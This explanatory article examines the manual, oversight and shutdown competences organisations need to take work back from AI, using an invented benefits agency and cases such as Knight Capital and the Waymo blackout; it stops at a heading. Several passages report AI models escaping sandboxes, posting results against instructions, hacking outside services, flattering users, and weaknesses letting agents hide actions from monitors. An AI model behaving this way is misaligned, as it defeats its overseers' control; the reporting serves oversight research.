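# Which human competences matter for being able to reverse delegation to AI

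## What does reversing delegation to AI mean, and which human competences does it draw on?

Delegation to AI means handing a task, including its decisions, to an AI system that then does it routinely. A public agency delegates benefits claims when its software reads each claim, decides it and triggers the payment, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter delegates very little. Reversal means taking back some or all of a delegated task, up to withdrawing the AI entirely. This can be hard because the people who used to do the task, check it or stop it lose practice or leave, so an organisation that wants the task back may have nobody to give it to. Psychologists were describing this difficulty in automated process plants and aircraft cockpits in the early 1980s, and it has returned with AI systems that do clerical and professional work.

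The amount of work an organisation has delegated to AI does not by itself show how hard the delegation would be to reverse. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes between what a person can do, how much they depend on AI, and how much work they actually hand over. Two offices may both send every claim to AI, but reversal would probably be easier for the one whose staff were deciding claims by hand last year than for one whose staff never had.

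### Three competences in one workplace

Suppose a benefits agency used to decide every claim by hand and has since given that work to an AI system. The agency and its figures are invented, and the figures are round to make the arithmetic easy.

| Input (invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Claims received | 100,000 a month |
| Claims one caseworker can handle | 200 a month |
| Caseworkers before the AI | 500 |
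| Staff who now oversee the AI | 40 |
| Cost of one member of staff | $80,000 a year |
| Training | one experienced caseworker can train three newcomers in four months |

Manual competence is the ability of enough people, with the right tools, to do the work without the AI. At the agency, this means a caseworker can open a disability claim, read the medical letters and payslips, apply the rules and write a decision that survives an appeal. The definition includes the number of people because even a superb caseworker clears only 200 claims a month.

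Oversight competence is the ability to specify delegated work, judge whether it is done well and correct it. For example, one of the 40 overseers might notice that refusals among self-employed claimants have risen gradually since a software update, check a sample of files, work out that the system misreads irregular income, and get the fault fixed.

Shutdown competence is the ability to stop a delegated system and leave it, and everything that depended on it, in a safe state, where they do no further harm. Suppose the agency has to stop its AI on a Tuesday and the next payment run is on Thursday. Somebody, who may never have decided a claim, must know which claims the system has half decided, how to keep existing payments going, and which automatic debt letters to hold back.

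The definition covers more than switching a system off because doing so does not undo the harm already done, as a Dutch benefits case shows. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk classifier on applications for childcare benefit from 2013 to 2019, and a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), a paper on what AI systems leave behind after their withdrawal, describes families left in debt and bankruptcy. It also cites government reports from 2021, after the authority had stopped using the classifier, that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress.

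The three competences overlap, since an overseer who can trace a fault in the income rule also knows something useful for a shutdown. But having one is weak evidence of having another. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* gives a worked example in which two groups with different learning histories have the same unaided accuracy, 68%, but differ in how well they cover the cases that the AI gets wrong. A test of unaided work would score the two groups alike, although they would not be equally good at catching the AI's mistakes.

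### A right to withdraw AI is not yet an ability

Most organisations that use AI may legally stop using it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation can keep both legal authority over a system and physical access to it, and still find intervention harder and harder because it has no workable alternative. What counts for them is whether delegation is reversible in practice, as against a "nominal right" to withdraw it. They name six things that bear on people's capacity to intervene:

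- whether people can locate the process that is causing trouble;
- whether they can observe what it does;
- whether anyone has effective authority to act;
- whether they can isolate or interrupt the relevant parts;
- how far important functions depend on the system;
- whether an independent fallback exists.

Authority is one of the six items. The list comes from conceptual analysis and no measurements support it, but the American government provided something close to a test of it in 2026.

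In February of that year President Trump ordered every federal agency to "immediately cease" using technology from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after the company refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But the order gave the Pentagon and other agencies that used Claude six months to phase it out, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. A memo of 6 March, made public by CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, set the limit at 180 days. The department's chief information officer, who signed the memo, wrote that she would consider exemptions only for mission-critical work where "no viable alternative exists".

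The people who had to carry out the order described a slower process. According to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), one contractor expected recertifying the systems built on Claude could take months, and the head of another contractor said certifying a replacement for an existing system would take 12 to 18 months. An official said staff were already doing some tasks, such as querying large datasets, by hand in Excel. Some users were delaying in the hope that the dispute would pass. Several of these sources were anonymous, and contractors who help the military adopt AI have reason to stress how hard it is to remove, so the longer estimates deserve some doubt.

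The actual delay was shorter than those estimates. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, an article for the Korean outlet iNews24, relayed a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was embedded in several systems. (The article puts the delay at about two months, but its own dates give a little over one.) The Pentagon needed some seven months in all, even with undisputed command over its own staff and a presidential order behind it. It mostly switched suppliers, with OpenAI and Google taking over much of the work. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, had described the fast-tracked migration of classified work in September. The episode therefore doesn't show how long a return to human analysts would have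 taken.

### Competence belongs to organisations as well as people

A case from Finland suggests that much of competence lies outside the individual. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an IT services firm of almost 1,000 employees that had used a specialised program for fixed-asset accounting for over a decade. The program wrote down the value of equipment and filled in the matching tax forms. In 2015 the firm replaced it with a general accounting package that did not automate this work, and the accountants found that they could not do it themselves.

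One accountant could not do the task because they had forgotten how, which is skill decay. A colleague could not because they had taken it on after the program was in place and had never known how, which is never-skilling. They also could not tell management what the new package needed, because they did not know everything the old one did. Somebody dropped the old package's allocation function as a "luxury feature", and for two years nobody allocated certain depreciation differences, until the balance sheet stopped matching.

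The accountants drew on more than memory to recover their lost competence. They copied the old program's report form into a spreadsheet, checked new calculations against historical data still viewable in the old interface, wrote manuals together, took courses, and bought advice from the old program's vendor. Part of that competence was in an archive, and part was in another company. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) accordingly describes the whole organisation, not only its accountants, as having become unable to perform the process. One limit of the evidence is that the researchers found only three employees who had worked with both systems.

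At the benefits agency, then, 500 people who know the rules would also need claim records that a human can read, software for entering decisions by hand, and signing authority, which the agency may have moved to the AI's overseers. They would also need the tacit knowledge that people pass on by working together and that manuals miss. Frimpong writes that organisations often expect capability to return naturally once a system is gone, and then find themselves short of skilled staff. He relies on the 2018 Finnish study for this, so his claim should not count as a second piece of evidence. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) concludes that a hospital, court or public agency can adopt AI and still keep its human capacity only if it treats that capacity as part of the system it maintains.

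### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why human backups fail. It is about industrial process control, where an operator watches an automatic plant and steps in when something goes wrong.

A designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The two most important are monitoring the automatic system and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it fails.

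Taking over a process requires skill, and physical skills deteriorate without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may have become a novice again. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the plant's response, because it could result from a fault in the plant or from the operator's own clumsy correction.

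The same goes for knowledge. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge noted a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators who now monitored them, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills. The Finnish accountant who had never learned the task was in the same position as those later generations.

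Taking over from automation also requires knowing the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has to step in suddenly lacks this knowledge and must act on minimal information. Human-factors researchers treat this together with the loss of skill as the out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which people who have gone from doing a task to monitoring its automation take over slowly and badly when the automation fails. One proposed remedy is to share control at levels between fully manual and fully automatic. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored this approach in a dynamic control task.

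The human backup has to take over when something is wrong with the process, and these unusual conditions require more skill than average. But the backup has had less practice, because automation has removed the easy parts of the job that provided daily exercise and left only the rare, hard cases. The last irony Bainbridge describes is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

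Monitoring is not an easy solution, because even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. It is also odd to ask operators to check a computer's decisions if the organisation installed the computer because it makes better decisions than they do. At best, a human can judge in general terms whether the decisions look acceptable.

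Bainbridge's points about swinging processes and sudden take-overs matter less at the agency than in a reactor control room. She thought people impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and a benefits claim can usually wait until a caseworker has read the file. She also allowed that where shutdown is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down, and then nobody has to be ready to take the controls. Her argument about knowledge and monitoring still applies to AI in an office. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes much the same arrangement for AI agents, with humans stepping in only for complex edge cases and critical failures. It warns of people who can delegate a task but can no longer judge the result, and of organisations that cut off their own supply of apprentices.

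It is at least plausible that skills fade with AI use too, since in trials summarised in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people who lost an AI assistant did worse than people who had never had one. But fading alone is not a reason to preserve a skill. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that maintaining obsolete skills takes time that people could spend learning better ones. If the agency kept all 500 caseworkers in practice, it would save nothing by using AI, and if it kept none, it would lose whatever option value there is in being able to change course later. The practical question between these extremes is which of the three competences must survive, in which organisations, and at what cost, for withdrawing AI to remain a real option.

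## What can be reversed short of removing AI altogether?

Suppose the overseer at the benefits agency confirms that the AI has wrongly refused self-employed claimants since its last software update. The agency has several options short of deciding all 100,000 monthly claims by hand. It could return to the earlier version, buy a different model, or stop the system from issuing refusals on its own. It could also have staff approve every decision, return self-employed claims to staff, replace the AI with simple rules, or pause it until someone has fixed the fault.

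The table lists the options roughly from mildest to strongest. Some of the times come from real cases, such as the Pentagon's seven months to change suppliers, and the rest are rough judgements.

| Option | What it cures | What it leaves in place | How quickly | Competence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | Faults that an update introduced | Older faults; decisions already made | Hours to days, if the old version still runs | Oversight, to notice the fault and date it |
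| Switch model or supplier | Faults of one model; a supplier's failure or a dispute with it | Faults that both models share; dependence on AI | Days for a simple task, months for an embedded system | Oversight, to specify the work and test the replacement |
| Narrow the permissions | Harmful actions that the AI can no longer take | Bad judgement within the remaining permissions | Hours to cut, weeks to restore safely | Oversight; shutdown, for whatever relied on the lost functions |
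| Make it advisory | Errors that a reviewer catches in time | Errors that the reviewer misses | Days if there are enough reviewers, otherwise months | Oversight, in many more people |
| Take back one class of cases | The AI's errors in that class | Its errors everywhere else | Weeks with practised staff, months without | Manual, for that class; oversight, to draw its boundary |
| Replace it with simpler rules | Decisions that nobody can predict or explain | Cases that the rules do not fit | Months | Oversight, to write the rules; manual, for the exceptions |
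| Pause it | Further harm while the pause lasts | The fault itself; a growing queue | Minutes to days | Shutdown; manual, for work that cannot wait |
| Withdraw it fully | Dependence on the AI | Past harm; all of the work | Months to years | All three |

### Changing the AI and keeping the delegation

Returning to an earlier version is the easiest option when an update caused the trouble. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and found that it had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. It started restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. The agency could be as quick if its supplier still offers the old version and somebody can tell when the refusals began to rise. If the old version also misread irregular income, but less often, going back would reduce the problem and probably make it harder to spot.

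Changing the version also does not undo decisions the AI has already made. *Intelligent AI Delegation* treats reversibility as a property of each task. A person can throw away a drafted email, but cannot take back a sent one or an executed trade. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, suggests building in a fallback that returns a system to its state before an AI decision. If the AI wrongly refused a claim, this fallback could restore the claimant's record, but it could not so easily restore the claimant's finances if they had borrowed to pay the rent.

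A second supplier protects the agency against the first one going bankrupt, raising its prices or falling out with the government. It protects against errors only if the two suppliers' models make different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

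To use invented figures, suppose 8,000 of the agency's monthly claims come from self-employed people, and each of two models wrongly refuses 5% of them. If the models' errors are independent, both will wrongly refuse the same claim in 0.25% of cases, or 20 a month. If the second model also makes half of the first model's errors, that number rises to 200. The agency would have the same problem if it kept the first model and used the second to check it.

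Models can become alike by learning from each other's published work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that found a better way to train a small language model and posted the method publicly, against instructions. When another company later tested Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on the same problem, Opus found the post, used the method and credited it. A mistake could presumably spread the same way.

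The customer may also be at fault. If the agency's instructions define income as last month's pay, every model that follows them will misjudge the income of a plumber who earns most of her money in winter. To find this out before switching models, the agency would have to test the new model on claims decided independently by someone who can judge them correctly.

### Narrower permissions

Taking away some of an AI's permissions limits the damage even before anyone understands the fault. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, after its models broke out of a controlled test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on any workload that could execute code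 or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It then restored a more limited way of executing code and assessed each workload before letting it resume.

Restoring the permissions took much longer than cutting them. In mid-August, a month after the hack, a significant number of workloads were still waiting for OpenAI to upgrade the environments they ran in. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated added 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. When the monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This is a sensible default because staff can act without first proving that something is wrong, but it requires people who can read an alert and judge it in half an hour.

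At the benefits agency, the equivalent would be to let the AI approve claims and draft refusals but not send them. From that day, wrong refusals would no longer reach claimants. Wrong approvals would continue, and someone would have to review the drafts.

### Approval of every action

If the AI is made advisory, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. How much control this returns depends on how much time each reviewer has. The agency's 40 overseers would each have to approve 2,500 claims a month. Working 160 hours a month, they would have just under four minutes per claim, whereas a caseworker deciding claims by hand spends 48 minutes. If a proper check took 12 minutes, the agency would need 125 reviewers. With only 40, it would build up a queue or, more likely, reviewers would approve files they had not read.

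*Intelligent AI Delegation* raises the general form of this question, using the idea of a "span of control" from management research to ask how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue. It gives no number and suggests that the answer will vary with the task. What reviewers must know is a separate problem from how many are needed.

Approval is much more practical when it covers only the most harmful decisions. If the AI refuses a fifth of claims, spending 12 minutes checking each refusal would take 25 people, leaving the agency 15 overseers to watch everything else.

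### Taking back one class of cases

The agency could instead take the self-employed claims back entirely. At 200 claims a month per caseworker, the 8,000 monthly claims would need 40 people, which is its whole oversight staff. If the overseers did this work, nobody would check the AI's other 92,000 decisions. The agency would also need a reliable way to pick out the self-employed claims. If the AI does the sorting, a claimant whose income it misreads may never reach a caseworker.

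Businesses that automated customer service have tried something similar, leaving routine enquiries to AI and giving people the difficult ones. The best-known is Klarna, a Swedish payments company, although its reversal was much smaller than many accounts suggest. Early in 2024, Klarna launched a chatbot that it said could do the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, announced that it would recruit people so customers could always speak to a human. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reported that the recruitment pilot had started with two agents.

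Klarna had also used human advisers alongside its chatbot throughout. The heise online article *After AI offensive* reported that several thousand advisers at outside contractors were still serving customers, and that Siemiatkowski wanted to replace them with Klarna's own workers in the future. So the pilot was mainly a plan to bring the human share of the work in-house. According to Big Technology, Klarna was hiring people for "higher-end conversations" it had previously outsourced, while its chatbot handled two-thirds of chats and was moving on to harder ones.

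Klarna's delegation to AI has grown since then. On an earnings call in November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, as Customer Experience Dive (2025) reported. These are the company's own figures. By February 2026 he expected Klarna's headcount to fall from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. He planned to get there without layoffs, by not replacing the roughly 20% of employees who leave each year. At that rate, a team that hires nobody loses about half its people in three years, and their knowledge goes with them even if management never decided to give it up.

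Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision to cut 45 customer service jobs within weeks because the staff had not yet left. The bank announced the cuts in July 2025 after introducing a "voice bot" to triage incoming calls, which it said had reduced call volumes. *WIN*, a post on the Finance Sector Union's website, reports that staff disagreed, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) describes a three-week review, after which the bank said on 21 August that it would keep the roles. The bank told Information Age that its assessment had been an error and the roles "were not redundant". The 45 employees could stay, move to another job in the bank or take the redundancy payment.

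The bank reversed the job cuts but kept the automation. By May 2026 its chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten customer conversations without an employee, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. The article also cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Nutun, a South African contractor, had cut hundreds of jobs supporting the bank's online chat. If the report is right, the bank would find it harder to return chats to people now than it did to return calls in 2025, because the people who used to answer the chats worked for another company and have left it.

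In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years after AI tools for quality control fell short. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* reported that the engineers included former Ford employees and people from its suppliers, and that Ford had not claimed to have dismissed all of them because of AI. Ford kept using AI alongside the engineers, so it mainly regained the competence to oversee AI. It could do so because the industry still had people who had learned the work before the tools arrived.

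It's unclear how common such reversals are. The same article cites a survey by Robert Half, a staffing firm, in which 32% of 2,000 American hiring managers said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of gains from AI or automation and later rehired for that exact role. A staffing firm has an interest in this finding, and managers' recollections don't show how much of the work returned to people. Of the managers who reported rehiring, 40% attributed this to institutional knowledge or context that AI could not replace, and 38% to a greater need for oversight or quality control than they had expected.

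### Simpler software

Replacing the AI with ordinary rules would let the agency predict and explain every automatic decision. A rule might renew a benefit if the claimant's household and reported pay have not changed. Such rules handle easy cases well and leave the rest to people. If they settled 60,000 of the agency's monthly claims, the other 40,000 would still need 200 caseworkers. CSIRO lists a similar drawback for any system with a switch that turns its AI off, since performance then depends heavily on the quality of the non-AI components.

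Someone also has to write the rules and may leave things out, as the Finnish firm did when it replaced its accounting program. A public agency that replaced its AI with rules might find out what it left out when people appeal its decisions.

### Pausing the system

A pause gives people more time, and how disruptive it is depends on whether the work can wait. OpenAI paused parts of its own use of AI at least three times in 2026.

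Earlier in the year OpenAI gave some staff access to an internal model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. In one test the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted its results on a public website despite instructions to post them only on an internal channel. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it, because checking actions individually had missed their combined effect. It then restored limited access, several weeks before it disclosed the episode on 20 July.

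OpenAI did its own evaluation of the repair. When it replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low-severity. A stricter judge might have rated one of the misses as more severe: a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine if it had not timed out.

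The next pause followed the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped reinforcement learning (a training stage in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Fortune reported that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued, so the company had paused the work it could most easily postpone.

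In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research environments at the company's direction. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet, which OpenAI fixed before restarting. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported that OpenAI also barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI therefore restarted with narrower permissions, and it relied on AI agents for part of the repair.

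Outsiders have confirmed little of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found several further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

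OpenAI did not explain in its July account who, if anyone, did the long-running model's work while it was unavailable. Perhaps nobody did, since work like disproving a conjecture in geometry, the model's best-known achievement, can wait. Benefit claims are more urgent. An 11-day pause at the agency would leave about 37,000 new claims waiting, and its 40 overseers could decide roughly 3,000 of them by hand, assuming they knew how. They could cover the most urgent claims if someone had identified them beforehand. The agency would also need to know how to stop the system safely in the middle of its work.

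### Full withdrawal and exit plans

If the fault has no acceptable repair, or voters decide that a machine should not refuse anyone benefits, the agency will have to withdraw the AI. Withdrawal ends the agency's dependence on the system and returns all of the work to people at once. The agency needs people to stop the system, people to decide claims, and people who understand the AI's former work well enough to notice which parts of it the new arrangement leaves out.

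The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial firms to plan how they would leave the provider of any outside computing service that supports a critical or important function. An AI model rented through the cloud would normally count as a computing service under the Act. Article 28 requires an exit strategy that lets the firm leave the contract without disrupting its business, falling short of its regulatory duties or harming the service its clients receive. The firm must document its exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house. Under Article 30, the contract must provide for a transition period during which the old provider keeps the service running.

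The provisions on exit do not mention staff or skills, but a delegated regulation of 2024 implies a need for them. It requires exit plans to be realistic and feasible, and a plan to bring work in-house is neither if none of the staff can do it. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on outsourcing arrangements* (2019) more explicitly directed banks to identify the human and financial resources an exit would require and how long it would take. Even there, "human resources" most naturally means the people who carry out the move, not the loan officers who would have to assess applications by hand afterwards.

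A bank could therefore have a good exit plan and still be unable to do without AI. The Act is about dependence on outside suppliers, and switching from one AI supplier to another is a legitimate way to end that. If the bank built and runs the AI system itself, there is no supplier to leave. To cover both situations, a supervisor could ask banks to also test a scenario in which every available model has the same fault and the bank must handle its most urgent cases with its own staff.

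## What must people know to shut a delegated system down safely?

If the benefits agency has to stop its AI on a Tuesday, with a payment run due on Thursday, that week it needs a few people who know how the system connects to everything around it, rather than 500 caseworkers. The table divides a shutdown into eight steps.

| Step | What somebody must know | Example at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | What normal output looks like, and which alerts matter | Refusals of self-employed claimants are rising |
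| Know what is running and where | Every copy of the system, and whatever feeds it or acts on its output | A second copy handles renewals for one region |
| Have the authority to stop it | Who may give the order, on what grounds, and who stands in at night | The duty manager may act without the director |
| Stop it in the right order | How each part reacts when another goes silent | Staff hold the debt letters first |
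| Deal with half-finished work | The state of each case, and which cases cannot wait | Some approved claims still await payment |
| Warn those who depend on it | Who uses the output, and how to reach them fast | The helpline, the bank that makes the payments |
| Confirm that it is off | What would reveal activity, other than the system's own status page | The payment records show no new decisions |
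| Keep it off | What could restart it, and who may allow that | Scheduled jobs, a supplier's automatic update |

To shut a benefits system down safely, people must know such things as which program to stop first. Very little of this knowledge is about benefits law. Suppose a separate program sends a debt letter to anyone who receives money without a current decision on file. If staff stop the AI first, old decisions expire, no new ones replace them, and the program sends debt letters to people who owe nothing. The person who knows this probably maintains the software and may never have met a claimant.

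Half-finished work is hard to handle mostly because there is so much of it. About 3,300 claims arrive each day, so if each spends three days in the system, about 10,000 are half decided at any moment. The 40 overseers would need five weeks to decide them all by hand. Even sorting them into urgent and less urgent, at five minutes per claim, would take each overseer about 21 hours, and they would miss Thursday's payment run. Sorting might take minutes if the system had recorded each claim's status in searchable form, but somebody has to build those records long before the shutdown.

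### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a fault in an automated trading system cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought by the US securities regulator, the SEC. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the order's findings.

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once it had filled an order, and did not retest the function.

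In July 2012 Knight set out to replace Power Peg with new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

The first warnings were 97 emails that an internal system sent to a group of staff before the market opened, starting at about 8:01 a.m. The emails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

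When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping because it received no signal that it had already filled them. Senior staff soon saw a large position building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen did not display limits and could not block orders. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades came from.

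Knight had no procedure for halting the router, and its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Returning to an earlier version was reasonable to try, since it is often the quickest fix for a bad update. It failed because the earlier version contained the fault, which had been harmless only because nothing was calling it. To realize this, someone would have needed to know what was on each server and what the flag used to do. Disconnecting the router from the market didn't require knowing either of these things. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

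In 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. The eventual loss was about $10 million per minute of trading. Disconnecting the router earlier would presumably have reduced the loss, but Knight would still have had to sell whatever the router had already bought.

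*SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a blog post published a few days after the order in October 2013, disputes the regulator's emphasis. It argues that the biggest failure was the missing test in 2005 and that many of the other alleged failings do not survive scrutiny. It may be right about the cause, but by the morning of 1 August it was too late to run that test, and a rule for disconnecting the router would have helped whatever the cause was.

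Knight at least saw within minutes that its own system was misbehaving. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, but OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that the attack was its own, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by OpenAI's agents on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue.

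### Waymo and the San Francisco blackout

Knight needed to stop its system sooner, but Waymo's driverless taxis did harm on 20 December 2025 by stopping on their own in the wrong places.

When a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go, then waits for an answer. The employee does not take control of the car, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explained.

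Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours, they had no notable trouble with the dark signals. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal, staff fell behind, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Over the whole period, it logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and Waymo says that some were unrelated to the lights.

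The city's account is less comfortable. According to the SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. In one case Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city. (The authority also writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which looks like a confusion of stops with cars.)

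Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software fault. Waymo could not handle requests for help from so many cars at once, and in his view it should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake, and argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the company could handle one.

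Waymo replied in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and was now adapting them to the fleet's present size. When it suspended service, it directed the cars to pull over and returned them to depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. By its January filing, it had also added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often.

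Judging by Waymo's own timeline, Koopman's rule would have stopped the service almost an hour sooner. That would have kept some traffic off the streets, but every car already out would still have had to cross dark junctions to reach a place to park. The new alert addresses his complaint fairly directly. The other change gives the cars more discretion, so Waymo dealt with its shortage of human checkers partly by reducing the need for checks. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this is enough, because Waymo declined at a city hearing in March to give its ratio of remote staff to cars.

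The blackout also shows that whether a stopped car is safe can depend on how many others have stopped nearby. Several cars waiting at the same junction can hold up a fire engine, even if one alone would only be a nuisance. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, has pushed for years for a minimum standard for the condition in which an automated vehicle may come to rest, because a car that pauses in a live traffic lane is not safe. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he also notes that robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. Staff may have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is hard if the system treats each car's request separately. Smith adds that no remote help could have reached the cars if the outage had taken down all wireless communication.

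It was also unclear who had the authority to take the cars off the road. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that he phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for their removal after hearing that some were blocking emergency vehicles, and that the company complied. A city can hardly rely on its mayor being able to reach a company's chief executive by phone, and Lurie asked for a direct line of communication during such events.

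### When stopping is the start of the work

A nuclear reactor, for example, remains dangerous after a successful shutdown. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but nobody can stop the decay of the radioactive fragments it has already produced.

A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat can generate about 1,000 megawatts of electricity. The usual textbook approximations give these values for its decay heat.

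| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 6.5% | 195 MW |
| One hour | 1.5% | 45 MW |
| One day | 0.4% | 12 MW |
| One week | 0.2% | 6 MW |

A day after shutdown, a nuclear reactor's core still gives off enough heat to boil away roughly 19 tonnes of water an hour. Someone must keep cooling it, which takes pumps or another way to move water, usually a power supply, and people who know what to do if these fail. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out most of the emergency power for cooling, and all three cores melted.

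The agency's backlog of claims would grow every day after a shutdown, whereas a reactor's decay heat falls. The first day would be the easiest, so managers might conclude too soon that the shutdown had gone well.

### What EU law requires of trading firms

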